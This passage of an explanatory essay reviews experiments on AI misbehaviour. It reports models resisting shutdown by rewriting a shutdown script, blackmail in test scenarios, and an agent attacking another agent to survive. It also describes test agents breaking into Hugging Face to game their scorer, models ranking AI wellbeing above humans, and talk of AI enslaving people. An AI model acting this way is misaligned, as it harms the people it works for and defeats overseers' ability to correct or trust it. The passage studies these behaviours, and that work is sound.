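The results fit means-ends reasoning, because the harmful acts served the models' goals. But the main weakness of the design is that only harmful acts could serve those goals. We can't tell how often a model would choose blackmail if it could protect its goal by raising an objection or asking a manager for help. The emails also resemble the opening of a thriller, where a secret affair is introduced so that someone can exploit it. A model that has learned to continue text might write the blackmail because it is the obvious next event.

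### Whether later models still do it

Newer models mostly pass these tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a prompting method for ethical reasoning, repeated two of the scenarios. It reports that every model clearly refused to leak confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, most responses were refusals or were cut off partway through what read like one. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

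According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The company believes the original cause of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, which is the imitation explanation. Anthropic can inspect the training data, but it is also judging its own product.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios similar to the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did.

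Researchers want unfamiliar tests because passing a test can be weaker evidence that a model is safe if it was trained on similar scenarios. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model still has a tendency to harm people who get in its way, and that a model without the tendency always passes. If a model with the tendency would pass an unfamiliar test only 5 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that it has the tendency to about 5 per cent. If training on similar scenarios has taught such a model to pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent.

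Anthropic trained the model on a small set of examples in which the AI gives advice on difficult ethical dilemmas that it does not face itself. These examples improved the model's test results as much as the invented scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. Because the examples are so unlike the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic still found less dramatic problems in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was standing in for someone else. Anthropic searched widely for such cases and presents them as case studies, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

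### Resisting shutdown and fighting to survive

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a simpler test by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

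Adding one sentence to the instructions prevented most of o3's resistance, which suggests that o3 was not mainly trying to survive. It may have treated the script as an obstacle to finishing the maths problems, and complied once the instructions made clear that the script took priority. That would still be means-ends reasoning, but toward a goal that came from the task.

Unclear instructions can't explain all of the resistance to shutdown, though. Palisade later told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most models resisted less often, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90 per cent of runs. We can't say why without knowing more about how xAI trained it.

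Other experiments test how models act when their survival is at stake. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents were running out of energy, and each could share its supply or attack the other to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and in one it reasoned that attacking might be "the only way to survive". The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. This drop runs against the common suspicion that models behave badly because they think a test is only a story.

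The percentages match five attacks in six trials and one in six, and the result could have changed substantially if a few trials had gone differently. The victims were other AI agents, so the experiment does not test whether an agent that attacks a rival machine for its energy would treat a human the same way.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) sets an AI's survival against harm to humans, but the researchers tell each agent in the standard prompt that its "primary goal is to survive". This makes survival the agent's final goal, whereas in the convergence argument it is only an instrumental one. An agent that fights to survive in this study may therefore only be following instructions.

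A later paper, *Survive at All Costs* (2026), links models' risky behaviour under threat to a "persona vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, in this case self-preservation. Adjusting this pattern changed how the models behaved, which supports the idea that they take on a self-protective character, perhaps learned from human writing. The result doesn't rule out means-ends reasoning, because a character who badly wants to survive will also look for ways to do so.

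### Ordinary tasks with little at stake

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful for some goal, such as keeping the model running. Programs then checked what each model had done to the computer, so the results did not depend on what the model said about its intentions.

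The tasks came in eight versions, which varied whether anyone was monitoring the model, how clear its instructions were, how much was at stake, how useful the forbidden act would be and whether an honest route was open. Lynch and colleagues also varied the conditions in their blackmail study, for example by removing the threat of replacement, but they did not give the model a harmless way to reach its goal. If the story stays the same and a model breaks rules more often when doing so is more useful, imitation becomes a less plausible explanation.

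Most of the models broke instructions in this way at least occasionally, but such cases were rare across the 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9 per cent. Assuming every model had the same number of runs, the two Gemini models did this about eight times as often, on average, as the other eight. Such a large difference on the same tasks suggests that a developer's training choices matter a great deal.

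This is the best evidence here that most current models do not routinely treat human instructions as obstacles. Its realism also limits it, because the models had little to gain from misbehaving. Even a model that would do serious harm for a large enough reward might behave well under those conditions, as in the earlier calculations about when takeover is worthwhile.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

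In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because the attack was real, it avoids the objection that the model was only playing a part in a story. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

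About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks usually started the search for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

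The agents were trying to get a passing score, and another company's computers seemed to hold useful information. This motive requires no hostility to humans and no opinion about their worth. Of all the cases here, this one most resembles the pi machine's reasoning about the power grid. OpenAI's set-up created the pressure by giving the agents tasks they could not complete honestly, but nobody scripted a scenario in which attacking another company was the obvious next step.

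The reasoning also rested on a mistake. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they thought the scorer would also check whether they had found them legitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the simpler cheat would have worked. On Hume's account, this false belief would make the agents' interest in Hugging Face unreasonable. If they had reasoned better about the scorer, they might have seen no need for the attack, although they would still have cheated.

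Agents that expected the scorer to disqualify them sometimes ran experiments that risked their own results but produced information for the others. An agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to do this if it still had a chance of passing. These agents may have adopted the group's success as a goal, or copied how people behave in teams.

METR's conclusions about motive are less certain than its count of the participants. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it acts.

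After the attack, OpenAI said that its models' tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions (Defense One, 2026). If the rate were 1 in 100 runs without them, a hundredfold fall would still leave a rate of 1 in 10,000, or 100 cases in a million runs.

### How choices become exchange rates

None of these tests shows whether a model thinks humans are worth less than AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. In one prompt, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to choose between saving the data that make up an OpenAI model from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness.

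Mazeika and colleagues put each pair to the model many times and in both orders, because its answers varied. They then assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ for the model, with random variation σ around it. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the difference between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 0.5 and both variations are 1, the model will choose the outcome with the higher average about 64 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best fit all the answers. If one set of values predicts the answers well, the model's choices are coherent.

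*Utility Engineering* tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 per cent of the time, so they rarely showed the circular preferences that keep Omohundro's traveller driving between three cities.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities and fitted a curve for each kind of good:

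*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that has the same utility as a given amount of another. The goods might be lives, or healthy years for some person or AI. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

A single exchange rate may not show whether a model is selfish, because the answer can depend on the amounts compared. Suppose, for illustration, that a model assigns *N* healthy years a utility of ln *N* + 0.7 for an AI and 2 ln *N* for a human. One year for the AI is then worth about 1.4 human years, so the AI seems to matter more. But 100 years for the AI are worth only about 14 human years, so the human seems to matter more.

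Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less favorable to outcomes in which their own values changed, as Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to keep their final goals would predict. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

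### Whether the choices reveal a preference

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to rate two lives equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated Mazeika and colleagues' comparison between countries with GPT-4o, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some nationalities over others, as in the original comparison. When a fifth, neutral answer was added, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

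Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the question. That seems right if the ranking is meant to show the model's considered view. But a weak bias could still matter when an agent has to choose, for example if it had one dose of medicine and two patients. The agent could toss a coin, but we don't know that it would. Khan and colleagues tested only nationality, so GPT-4o might not be as neutral between a human and an AI.

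Other evidence makes it harder to treat a model's answers as measurements of one fixed set of values. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $300 for one room and $200 for another, they should pay $100 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers often broke such rules, and no single utility function fitted them well. These were judgments about what other people want, so they are only indirect evidence against the claim that models have coherent values of their own.

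Even a coherent ranking might not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models rank outcomes consistently. The fitted utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

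| What differed between the two entries | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but not for outcomes they had said they preferred. Even if they didn't believe in the sponsor, they were not simply ignoring what was at stake, because harmful outcomes made their work worse in the same imaginary competition.

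If Zhou and Ackerman are right, a model that ranks its own wellbeing above a person's may not be motivated to act on that ranking. But a model's good answers are also less reassuring, because it may not be motivated to act on them either. Models did no better work for the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than for a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, or any choice between AI and human lives.

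Preferences could also affect behaviour in ways other than writing quality. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested models in a virtual environment with costs and rewards. Only some models' actions matched their stated preferences, and the match was closer in some conditions than in others. A biased ranking may therefore be more likely to affect an AI's advice than to make it work hard for its own survival.

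Models may also care about one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five recent models in seven situations involving other AI agents. Their behaviour was often consistent with concern for the other agents' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most, and was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress. Concern for other AIs doesn't imply less concern for humans. It could still make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with one another, although according to the paper it is unclear whether this happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

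### Narrow training and talk of ruling humans

Some models have said that AI should rule over humans. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The training included nothing about the place of humans in the world, but when the researchers asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

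A control experiment suggests that the models reached that conclusion through imitation, and it is hard to see how they could have reasoned their way to it from faulty code. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, the same kind of code did not have this effect. So the models seem to have learned from the apparent malice of secretly giving people bad code. If most writers who would do that are villains, a model that learns to write like them may start to talk like a villain about other things too.

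In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this explanation. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers worse, and weakening it improved them.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on fewer stories about evil AI did not protect them from later corruption. The four models it tested had different mixtures of text about AI in their early training. The mixture affected how they behaved at first, but all four became broadly misaligned after further training on any of three harmful datasets.

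Some of the models' answers had nothing to do with AI. One called for total censorship to limit cultural and political diversity, and another claimed that men should make most of society's decisions. The models seem to have learned a general tendency to favor domination, whether by men over women or by machines over humans. Their remarks about AI rule are therefore poor evidence that a capable system would conclude by reasoning that it is superior. Such models could still be dangerous, because one that only imitates a tyrant could cut off a city's electricity if it controlled the power grid.
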